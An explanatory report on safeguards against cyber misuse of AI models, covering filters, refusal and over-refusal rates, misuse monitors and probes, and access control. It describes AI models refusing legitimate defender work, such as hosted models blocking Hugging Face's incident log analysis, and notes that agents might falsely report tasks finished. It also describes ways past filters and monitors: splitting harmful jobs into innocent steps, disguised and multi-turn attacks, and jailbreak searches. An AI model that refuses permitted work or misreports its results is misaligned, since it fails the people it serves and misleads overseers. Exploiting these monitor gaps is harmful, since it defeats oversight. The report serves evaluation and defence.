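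A classifier with only two inputs, whether the request contained attack vocabulary (such as "exploit" or "payload") and whether the user claimed to have authorisation, scored 0.57. One that used an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.83, so the models were not just matching words. Campbell and colleagues think the models had learned a region of meaning close to harmful requests, and that many legitimate requests fall inside it. What defines the region is still unknown.

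### Filters

The simplest filter is a word list, which takes little compute and is easy to update. But a list that blocks the word "ransomware" also blocks an administrator trying to recover from an attack, and it misses a request that describes the same program in other words. Code analysis, which searches the code a model generates for known patterns, is better suited to catching insecure code than to catching malware.

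A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests or answers, and can take more of the context into account than a word list. Activation probes do a similar job using the model's internal state. A general-purpose language model can also act as a filter, though its refusal training may make it refuse the task. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tried using language models to label harmful answers, and found that Google's Gemma 2 models sometimes refused.

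Anthropic uses classifiers on both the requests to Claude Fable 5 and its answers. It trained them to distinguish four categories of use. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware, destroying data, evading security software | Block |
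| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

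A port scan of a public system falls into the third category, so an administrator's request for one may be blocked. The boundary between the second and third categories depends partly on other companies' models. As those models get better at finding flaws, Anthropic should block fewer requests to find them, even if neither Fable 5 nor its users change.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. A hypothetical classifier might catch 80 of every 100 harmful requests and block 1 percent of harmless ones on a lenient setting, and catch 97 and block 6 percent on a strict setting. On a service with 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests a day, the strict setting would block 17 more harmful requests and 5,000 more harmless ones each day. Whether that is worthwhile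 depends on how harmful those 17 requests are.

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then introduced a stricter classifier. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

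The 99 percent is the recall for one known technique, so we can infer little from it about techniques that nobody has reported. The extra protection may also have been small. Anthropic tested other models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if it was right, many programmers are facing extra blocks that add little protection.

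### Why code is harder to filter than toxic text

A threat or a racial slur is usually recognisable from the text, at least with some context, but the harm in dual-use code often isn't. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models often answered requests for remote-access malware directly, even though the requests described an illicit use. They suggest this may be because remote-access tools have many legitimate uses, such as technical support.

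The topic of a request is a poor guide to whether a filter should block it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that an explanation of ransomware and a working copy of it share a topic, but only the copy can lock a hospital's files. A filter that judged by topic would block both or allow both.

Asking users about their purpose is unreliable because a filter can't check the answer. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three frontier models refused one request and complied with another that differed only in its preamble.

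The framework's alternative is to judge the content by five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm could follow if the user did intend an attack
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing
- how much technical expertise the answer supplies

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* assesses the first property against the whole attack, including the steps that remain. A basic port scanner would do well under this scheme because it contributes only an early step, takes little expertise to write, and is something administrators often need. A working exploit for an unpatched hospital system would do much worse, whatever the user said about it. The framework sets no threshold, since organisations differ in how much risk they accept.

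A filter that judges each request by its content can still miss a malicious job split into harmless-looking parts, even if it judges every part correctly. Most of a malicious program's functions, such as reading files or sending data over a network, also appear in ordinary software. Zhuo and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of output filters when the model is an agent, because the harm may come from a sequence of actions rather than any single one. Detecting it requires monitoring the whole session.

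### How often models give harmful answers

Scale AI tested six models in September 2026 on 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse. The requests covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each test consisted of one request and one answer. A language model acting as judge recorded a violation if the answer was oriented towards attack and specific enough to act on.

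Oathout and colleagues report that the most permissive model, an open-weight one, gave a violating answer to 44 percent of the requests, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent, or fewer than 19 requests. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if customers believe that models differ and that testing reveals the differences. Even so, errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap between 44 percent and 1 percent, though they could easily change the order of the best two models.

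These percentages don't measure how often the models help real criminals, who don't choose their requests from a balanced list of categories and tactics. The 44 percent for the open-weight model also applies only to the default version, before any retraining by users.

The percentages also count every violation equally. To judge how serious a finding is, Scale uses a more detailed method that scores the request and the answer separately. A grader rates the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The grader then rates the uplift by what the user would still have to supply. A working program provides more uplift than an explanation, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the program.

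The two ratings together determine the severity. If a model provides a working scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium when the user asked for help checking their own code, but critical when the user named a target. When the user names a victim, the model fails if it describes a method, even without providing code.

Helping someone check their own code can count as a finding because, according to Scale, a model can fail a defensive question by responding with working attack code. The scanner in the example presumably does more than the user needed. But many legitimate security tools are also working attack tools, so a developer who applied this rule carelessly would train a model to refuse useful work. Scale therefore also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It writes four versions of the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

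*Code Red!*, from April 2025, is an earlier and much broader test. Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote 509 harmful programming requests in three categories (copyright, malware, and unfair or dangerous uses) with 26 subcategories, from keyloggers to biased code. They sent the requests to 70 models and sorted the answers into refusals, harmless information, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. They counted answers with a warning as harmful because the user can ignore the warning and keep the code.

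Three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 answers. Their agreement was 0.91 or higher on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used these labels to train an automatic classifier, which agreed with the human labels at about 0.82. This is accurate enough to compare groups of models, but small differences between individual models may not mean much.

The models varied widely. Meta's Llama 2 models mostly gave harmless information, while some models that other developers had retrained without refusals hardly ever refused. In a ranking of the 70 models from fewest to most harmful answers given without a warning, the three built specifically for code came 20th, 49th and 62nd. Training a model for programming evidently didn't make it better at recognising harmful programming requests.

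Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27), so size accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that companies able to train large models may spend more on safety.

*Code Red!* has two limitations common to many such tests. It discarded requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, which are the hardest for a filter to judge. It also measured whether models were willing to help, not how good their help was, so malware that didn't run counted the same as malware that did. Most of the 70 models it tested are now obsolete.

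The first version of CyberSecEval, from 2023, tested whether a coding assistant wrote insecure code and whether it would help with cyberattacks. The second version added a measure of false refusals. RedCode, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether coding agents will run risky code and whether they will write malicious programs. HarmBench covers cybercrime among other harms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now marks it as saturated, which generally means that a benchmark no longer separates the best models.

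An adapted CyberSecEval is still in use as one of five tests in the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without external filters, since a malicious user would leave those out. The index therefore compares whole deployments, and a closed model with mediocre refusal training could still score well because of a good filter.

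Like *Code Red!*, the index doesn't test requests that could be either legitimate or harmful. Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. A safe model must score high on such a test, but a high score doesn't show whether the model will help a security team.

Determined adversaries still get past some models' refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of doing so varied more than a hundredfold among the models it covers.

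### How often models refuse defenders

Campbell and colleagues measured over-refusal using the requests from the student competition. All of the requests came from people defending systems with permission, so every refusal was a mistake. Overall, the models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 percent.

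The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3 percent about malware analysis and 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about log analysis. These figures include vague answers that avoided practical detail, so the rate of outright refusals was lower.

Models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed these claims but kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the claim itself, rather than from students mentioning permission mainly when asking for something sensitive.

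The models may have learned to discount such claims because attackers often make them too. This is understandable, since the models can't check the claims, and it is one reason to verify users outside the conversation.

When a request contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, the models refused it half the time. This is the study's most striking result, but it deserves less weight because the published averages imply that only about ten requests had both, so a few different answers would have changed it considerably.

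All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent, refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards hand over to the weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of user sessions (The Hacker News, 2026). That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. If one session in ten involved security and all the blocks fell on those sessions, up to half of them could be affected. SC Media reports that complaints from security researchers, including the head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, appeared to confirm that Fable 5 blocked harmless cyber tasks.

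Filters also hinder programmers outside security. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 with strict cyber safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noticed that in Anthropic's own results Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to security. Because the two products have identical weights, the gap is an unusually clean measurement of how much a filter reduces performance, although only on one benchmark.

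Over-refusal can do the most damage during an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines.

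The blocked task was log analysis, for which Campbell and colleagues had found no refusals. The students' logs may have contained less attack material, or the newer safeguards may have been stricter. A model that rarely refuses a type of task may still refuse it when the evidence looks dangerous. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so under that policy these blocks would have been false positives. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

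In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that attackers avoid this problem entirely by choosing models that don't refuse. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. Hugging Face gives similar advice, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Bianco's claim is a little too strong. Attackers who switch to open-weight models lose some capability, since AISI found those models to be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Attackers who want the strongest hosted model still face its refusals. But the asymmetry is real for work that an open-weight model can do well, which already includes a good deal of cybercrime.

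### What single-turn tests miss about coding agents

Nearly all the rates so far come from tests with one request and one answer. Anthropic's launch evidence for Fable 5 was similar. The Hacker News reports that an outside tester found the model complied with none of the tester's harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 publicly known techniques for getting around refusals. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how the model would behave over a long session.

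Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested frontier models with single requests and with longer conversations. The models' ranking and the kinds of failure differed between the two tests. A company that chose a model by its single-request score could therefore pick the wrong one for a product whose users have long conversations.

Single-turn scores are even less informative about a coding agent, because most of its steps don't come from the user. A single-turn test can't show whether the agent would notice partway through a task that the machine belongs to someone else, or whether it would then stop. It also can't measure how much more useful a faulty attack program becomes when the agent can run it and fix the errors. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing the model as an agent that writes and runs code, with security experts judging whether the result is dangerous.

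A filter's errors also accumulate over many steps. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless steps and catches only 2 percent of malicious steps that look nearly harmless. If the errors are independent, an honest user's agent that takes 50 steps has about a 39 percent chance of at least one mistaken block. A malicious job made up of ten nearly harmless-looking steps gets through completely about 82 percent of the time. The filter interrupts a lot of honest work and stops little of the malicious work, despite its low false-positive rate per step. In reality the errors would be correlated, because a filter that blocks one step of a project will often block the next.

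A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent may instead report that it has finished while leaving a system exposed. They did not test any agents, so how often this happens is unknown.

Some developers run agent tests before release. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents about as often as other recent Claude models, and still helped with dual-use and harmless security tasks.

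## Tests of misuse monitors

A monitor that follows a whole session may catch harmful jobs that get past filters by being split into smaller requests. A coding agent may work for some time before it does any damage, so the provider may still be able to stop it. But false alarms can accumulate over a long session, as they do with filters.

### Following a coding session

A coding session is a growing list of messages: the user's requests, the model's reasoning and answers, the commands it runs and their results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by how much of this list it reads, how often it gives a score, and what the score measures. The provider picks a threshold, and the monitor flags the session at the first score that reaches it.

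A monitor can flag a session too early or too late, so Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their simulated sessions, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The harm window is therefore messages 25 to 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the session before anything had happened, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

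### Text monitors

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the session and rates it against a written policy. The provider can change the policy by editing the monitor's prompt. The main drawback is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service. The relative cost can be higher for long sessions. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each and the monitor rereads everything after each step, the monitor processes about 5 million tokens for a 100,000-token session, although storing earlier computations can save much of this work.

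Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 session transcripts to compare text monitors. In some, a user splits a harmful job into steps that look innocent separately. Others contain a prompt injection. The benchmark also includes harmless sessions. They tested 17 monitor configurations, each with a threshold set to flag at most 10 percent of the harmless sessions. The results below are for four of these configurations, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model.

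| What the monitor reads and rates | Split jobs caught | First flag in harm window | Injections caught | First flag in harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Everything so far; the intent of the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Everything so far; the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
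| Quotations extracted from everything so far | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the history helped considerably with split jobs. For injections, what the monitor rated mattered more than whether it read the history. The monitor that rated intent did little better than guessing, probably because harmful and harmless sessions both contain the malicious instructions and differ only in whether the agent follows them.

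The best of these monitors placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the split jobs. Most of the other flags were early, often during preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for early flags because they would interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything harmful. A provider might reasonably disagree, since 20 of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected came after some harmful content had already appeared in the session. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of jobs flagged in time by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

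Pramod and colleagues also tested the monitors on altered copies of the harmful sessions, in which the agent refused at the point where it had originally started to do harm. On most of the underlying models, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. These flags are mistakes if the purpose is to block an agent, but many of them could be useful for finding accounts that deserve a closer look.

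The benchmark has some weaknesses. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated many of the tool results, and language models decided where the harm began in the split jobs. When two models labelled the same 40 sessions, they chose the same message 67.5 percent of the time. The 10 percent limit on false flags is also far too high for a large service, since it would allow 100,000 of them per million harmless sessions.

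A provider can also train a text monitor on labelled examples, but it may have few real cases of misuse. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether examples from a related task could help. They trained open-weight Qwen3 models on synthetic conversations labelled by whether the user wanted help with cyber harm. They then had the models judge whether an agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested.

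Training on the cyber conversations produced 75 percent of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. Adding cyber examples to a small set of agent transcripts kept helping even when the cyber examples outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. However, the target task concerned agents that misbehave on their own, so the 75 percent figure may differ for malicious users in long coding sessions.

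Martin and Roger also found two ways in which the trained models stopped following their prompts. In "overflowing", a model trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt covered only cyberattacks. In "sticking", a model kept doing its old task after the prompt had changed. For example, a model told to check whether the user was French still answered yes for conversations about cyber harm. If a provider relaxed its policy to allow penetration testing by verified customers, a monitor with this problem might keep flagging them. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy.

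### Activation probes

As a language model processes each token, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. An activation probe takes these numbers as input instead of the text. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations that the main model has already computed. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the activations, so a company that builds a product on another developer's API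 generally can't add one. A typical probe also has to be retrained when its policy changes.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long prompts were particularly hard to classify. In one test, the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all harmless code, and some had a harmful request inserted. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks, because a few hundred suspicious tokens hardly change an average over 900,000. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless prompts.

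Their preferred design averages the scores within short windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the long harmless prompts, even though its training data contained only short prompts. The table compares it with a text monitor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
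| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did about as well as the text monitor on many of these tests and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did much worse on disguised attacks and on conversations that gradually became malicious, which are probably the most relevant to a long session with a coding agent. These probes also processed only the user's side of the conversation, so they could not detect harm that first appeared in the agent's commands.

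In setting the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues chose to count a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security request. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic. With these weights, people who work in security get more of the false alarms. Google has since deployed probes informed by this research in Gemini.

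### Two-stage monitoring

A provider can run a low-compute probe on all traffic and send only the suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute. Because the probe's flags lead to another check instead of a refusal, the provider can make the probe quite sensitive.

In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe clears any prompt that scores below a lower threshold, flags any that scores above a higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini. With about 8 percent of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash did alone. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also did better than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlapped considerably, though, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

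Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses two stages to protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Attackers could evade it by spreading a harmful request across harmless material, or by getting answers that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic therefore trained a classifier to judge the prompt and answer together. This classifier was harder to fool but used about 50 percent more compute.

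The two-stage version used about a fortieth as much compute. A linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Combining them helped because they tended to make different mistakes in tests on recorded attacks.

Anthropic ran the two-stage system for a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without blocking any of it. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. The 2025 system had a reported refusal rate of 0.38 percent, but a more recent implementation of its design refused only 0.073 percent, so the two-stage design accounts for little of the improvement.

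Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that would work on most of eight target questions. In about 198,000 attempts they found one high-risk weakness, which exposed answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No attack exposed all eight. Testers had found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were no more robust, we would expect about four in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 percent chance of one or none. The new system may well be more robust, but this comparison isn't enough to show it.

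Cunningham and colleagues did not test the system on cyber misuse. A rate as low as 0.05 percent would probably be harder to achieve there because so much legitimate programming looks like an attack. OpenAI uses a longer sequence of checks to detect misalignment in its internal agents. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the sequence starts with activation probes, continues with a model that reviews the case and an agent that investigates it, and can end with a human response.

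### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

The most detailed test of a monitor on coding agents comes from Reflection AI, developer of the large language model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Iris Cyber Probe, published in November. The probe was meant to flag a harmful request, stop flagging while the model refused it, and resume if the model began to help.

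For each token, Iris takes 5,120 activations from one of Beam's layers and compresses them into 64 numbers. It uses these to update a 128-number running summary of the session, then calculates a harm score from the summary. A command's score can therefore depend on what the user asked for earlier. The amount of computation per token stays the same however long the session gets. Iris has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth of Beam's 501 billion.

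Reflection AI trained Iris on 52,387 sessions with about 1.04 million labelled chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. Just over half of the sessions came from deployment data, and most of the rest came from an automated system in which one AI agent tried to get another to complete harmful and harmless tasks. A language model divided the sessions into chunks and answered a series of policy questions about each one. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled.

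A probe was much better at locating harm when it was trained with a label for each chunk of a session rather than one label for the whole session. In a comparison of two otherwise identical probes, the one trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests and the one trained on session labels scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

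Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three text monitors on 6,282 other sessions. One of the text monitors ran on Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, then repeated the test with a limit of 1 percent.

| Measure on the test sessions | Iris, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Iris, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
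|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

With the 5 percent limit, Iris was much better at locating harm but only slightly better at recognising harmful sessions, which takes just one flag per session. At this setting, a provider that only wants to know which accounts to investigate would gain little from Iris apart from the lower cost, while one that wants to stop a particular command would gain more. With the 1 percent limit, Iris also detected more harmful sessions than any of the text monitors, the best of which detected 73.3 percent.

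In about a third of the 2,828 harmful sessions, Iris had raised no flag by the end of the first harmful chunk. Its first flag came later in 795 of these sessions, and it never flagged the other 168. In the remaining sessions, its first flag came during the first harmful chunk (1,586) or before it (279).

The comparison probably favours Iris. The same labelling procedure produced both the training data and the correct answers for the test, so Iris had about a million examples of how that procedure labels chunks. The text monitors had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The labels also contain mistakes. When the researchers inspected chunks from harmful sessions that were labelled harmless but flagged by Iris, many appeared to contain harmful content. The test also leaves out the unlabelled chunks, which are likely to be the most ambiguous, whereas a monitor on a live service has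 to score everything. Finally, Reflection AI was testing its own product.

With the 1 percent limit, Iris detected 92 percent of harmful sessions from its synthetic campaign but only 73 percent of those from deployment.

Alfano and colleagues also ran three tests on outside data, keeping the thresholds fixed:

- On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat, Iris flagged 0.56 percent, or 18 sessions, at the 5 percent setting. The text monitors flagged between none and 0.09 percent, though they scored whole sessions instead of following each token.
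- On single requests from CyberSecEval, the text monitors did better than Iris when few false alarms were allowed. Iris's advantage seems to be specific to long sessions with agents.
- In a replay of attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made against Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. But 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test still had at least one success that Iris missed, compared with 77 that had at least one success before monitoring.

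The attacking agent in the replay had never encountered Iris, so it could not have learned what Iris misses. The fall to 0.56 percent is therefore better evidence about attackers who don't adapt than about determined ones.

Alfano and colleagues measured how Iris affected Beam while Beam served 64 simultaneous users on four Nvidia B300 processors. When Iris shared one of these processors, Beam's output fell by 4.8 percent, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When Iris had a fifth processor to itself, Beam's output fell by only 0.6 percent, but output per processor fell by about 20 percent because the setup used 25 percent more processors. Sharing is cheaper, so it is the better option unless users are very sensitive to delay.

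### How many flags are right

Suppose a service that uses Iris handles a million coding sessions and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, are harmful. We assume Iris detects 93.1 percent of harmful sessions (its measured rate for chunks, slightly below its rate for sessions) and flags 0.56 percent of harmless ones, as it did on SWE-chat. Iris would then correctly flag 931 harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 5,594 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

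The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations on the example show.

| Assumptions | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 931 | 5,594 | 1 in 7 |
| Only 0.01% of sessions are harmful | 93 | 5,599 | 1 in 61 |
| Harmless sessions resemble Reflection AI's own test set (5.44% flagged) | 931 | 54,346 | 1 in 59 |
| The 1% setting (80.2% recall, 0.09% of harmless sessions flagged) | 802 | 899 | Nearly 1 in 2 |

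If the provider automatically blocked every flagged session, it would interrupt six harmless sessions for each harmful one. A programmer who ran 500 harmless sessions a year would have about three interrupted. This might be tolerable if the agent only paused or gave a more cautious answer, but much less so if the provider ended a long job or suspended the account. The 1 percent setting looks considerably better for automatic blocking, since it produces nearly 4,700 fewer false flags and only 129 fewer true ones.

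The provider could send those less certain flags to human reviewers, but only about one in 37 would be harmful. Reviewers who see so few real cases may start to dismiss flags too quickly. Reviewing all 6,525 flags from the original example at ten minutes each would take about 1,090 hours. Human review is also slower than an agent. In the RAND retest, Claude Code finished every challenge in under an hour, so a reviewer who opened the case the next morning could help close the account or warn the victim but could not stop the attack.

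A text monitor could check Iris's flags before reviewers see them. If it confirmed 90 percent of the true flags and cleared 90 percent of the false ones, about 838 true and 559 false flags would remain, so 60 percent would be correct. Reviewers could manage that number, and the text monitor would have to read fewer than 1 percent of all sessions. However, the 90 percent figures are hypothetical, and the text monitor would clear fewer of the false flags if a language model also mistakes the harmless sessions that Iris flags for misuse.

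## Access control in operation

Access control can identify a provider's users, which helps the provider respond more sensibly to a monitor's flags. It can also withhold the most dangerous capabilities from most users, which leaves fewer sessions for the monitor to assess.

### Forms of access control

Providers combine several measures, each aimed at a different problem:

- Rate limits are meant to stop large automated campaigns.
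- Waiting lists and invitations stage the release of a new capability, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.
- Regional limits exclude places where the provider can't verify users or where someone might divert the capability to another purpose.
- Identity checks deter people who rely on anonymity and make it harder for a banned user to open a new account.
- Tiers of permission give verified users only what their work requires, so one mistaken approval doesn't unlock everything.
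- Rerouting sends suspicious requests to a less capable model. An honest user still gets an answer, and an attacker gets weaker help.

Rate limits work much better together with identity checks. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day, and an attacker wants to probe 10,000 websites with 50 requests each. This would take 500 days with one account, but only five with 100 accounts. How much the limit slows the attacker therefore depends on how hard it is to open 100 accounts, and identity checks make that harder. The limit does not stop an attacker who needs only 500 requests to attack one chosen victim.

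A provider can also limit the scale of use by withholding API access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in its own products but delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

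At first, anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cyber abilities while a monitor checked for misuse and recorded strikes against accounts. Only people who often did high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning, had to verify their identity to keep those abilities.

Verified users could continue with penetration testing, malware analysis and similar work, but they still could not use the model to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also invited security researchers to express interest in a separate programme with more permissive models.

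OpenAI rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the company expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no percentage. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, so a user could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated work until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

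Rerouting can also be hard to notice. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, although the API logs showed which model answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread, a paying user described investigating a sudden slowdown and finding GPT-5.2 in the logs. The user later reported that the rerouting had returned even after they verified their identity.

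Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected other developers' complaints. One developer was reorganising a user interface, and another was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. These anecdotes suggest that the classifier could mistake work unrelated to security for an attack, but we can't tell from them how often it did.

In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. It could help analyse compiled programs without their source code, which is useful for studying malware. OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict the use of such models under zero data retention or on third-party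 platforms, where it has less information about users and their purposes.

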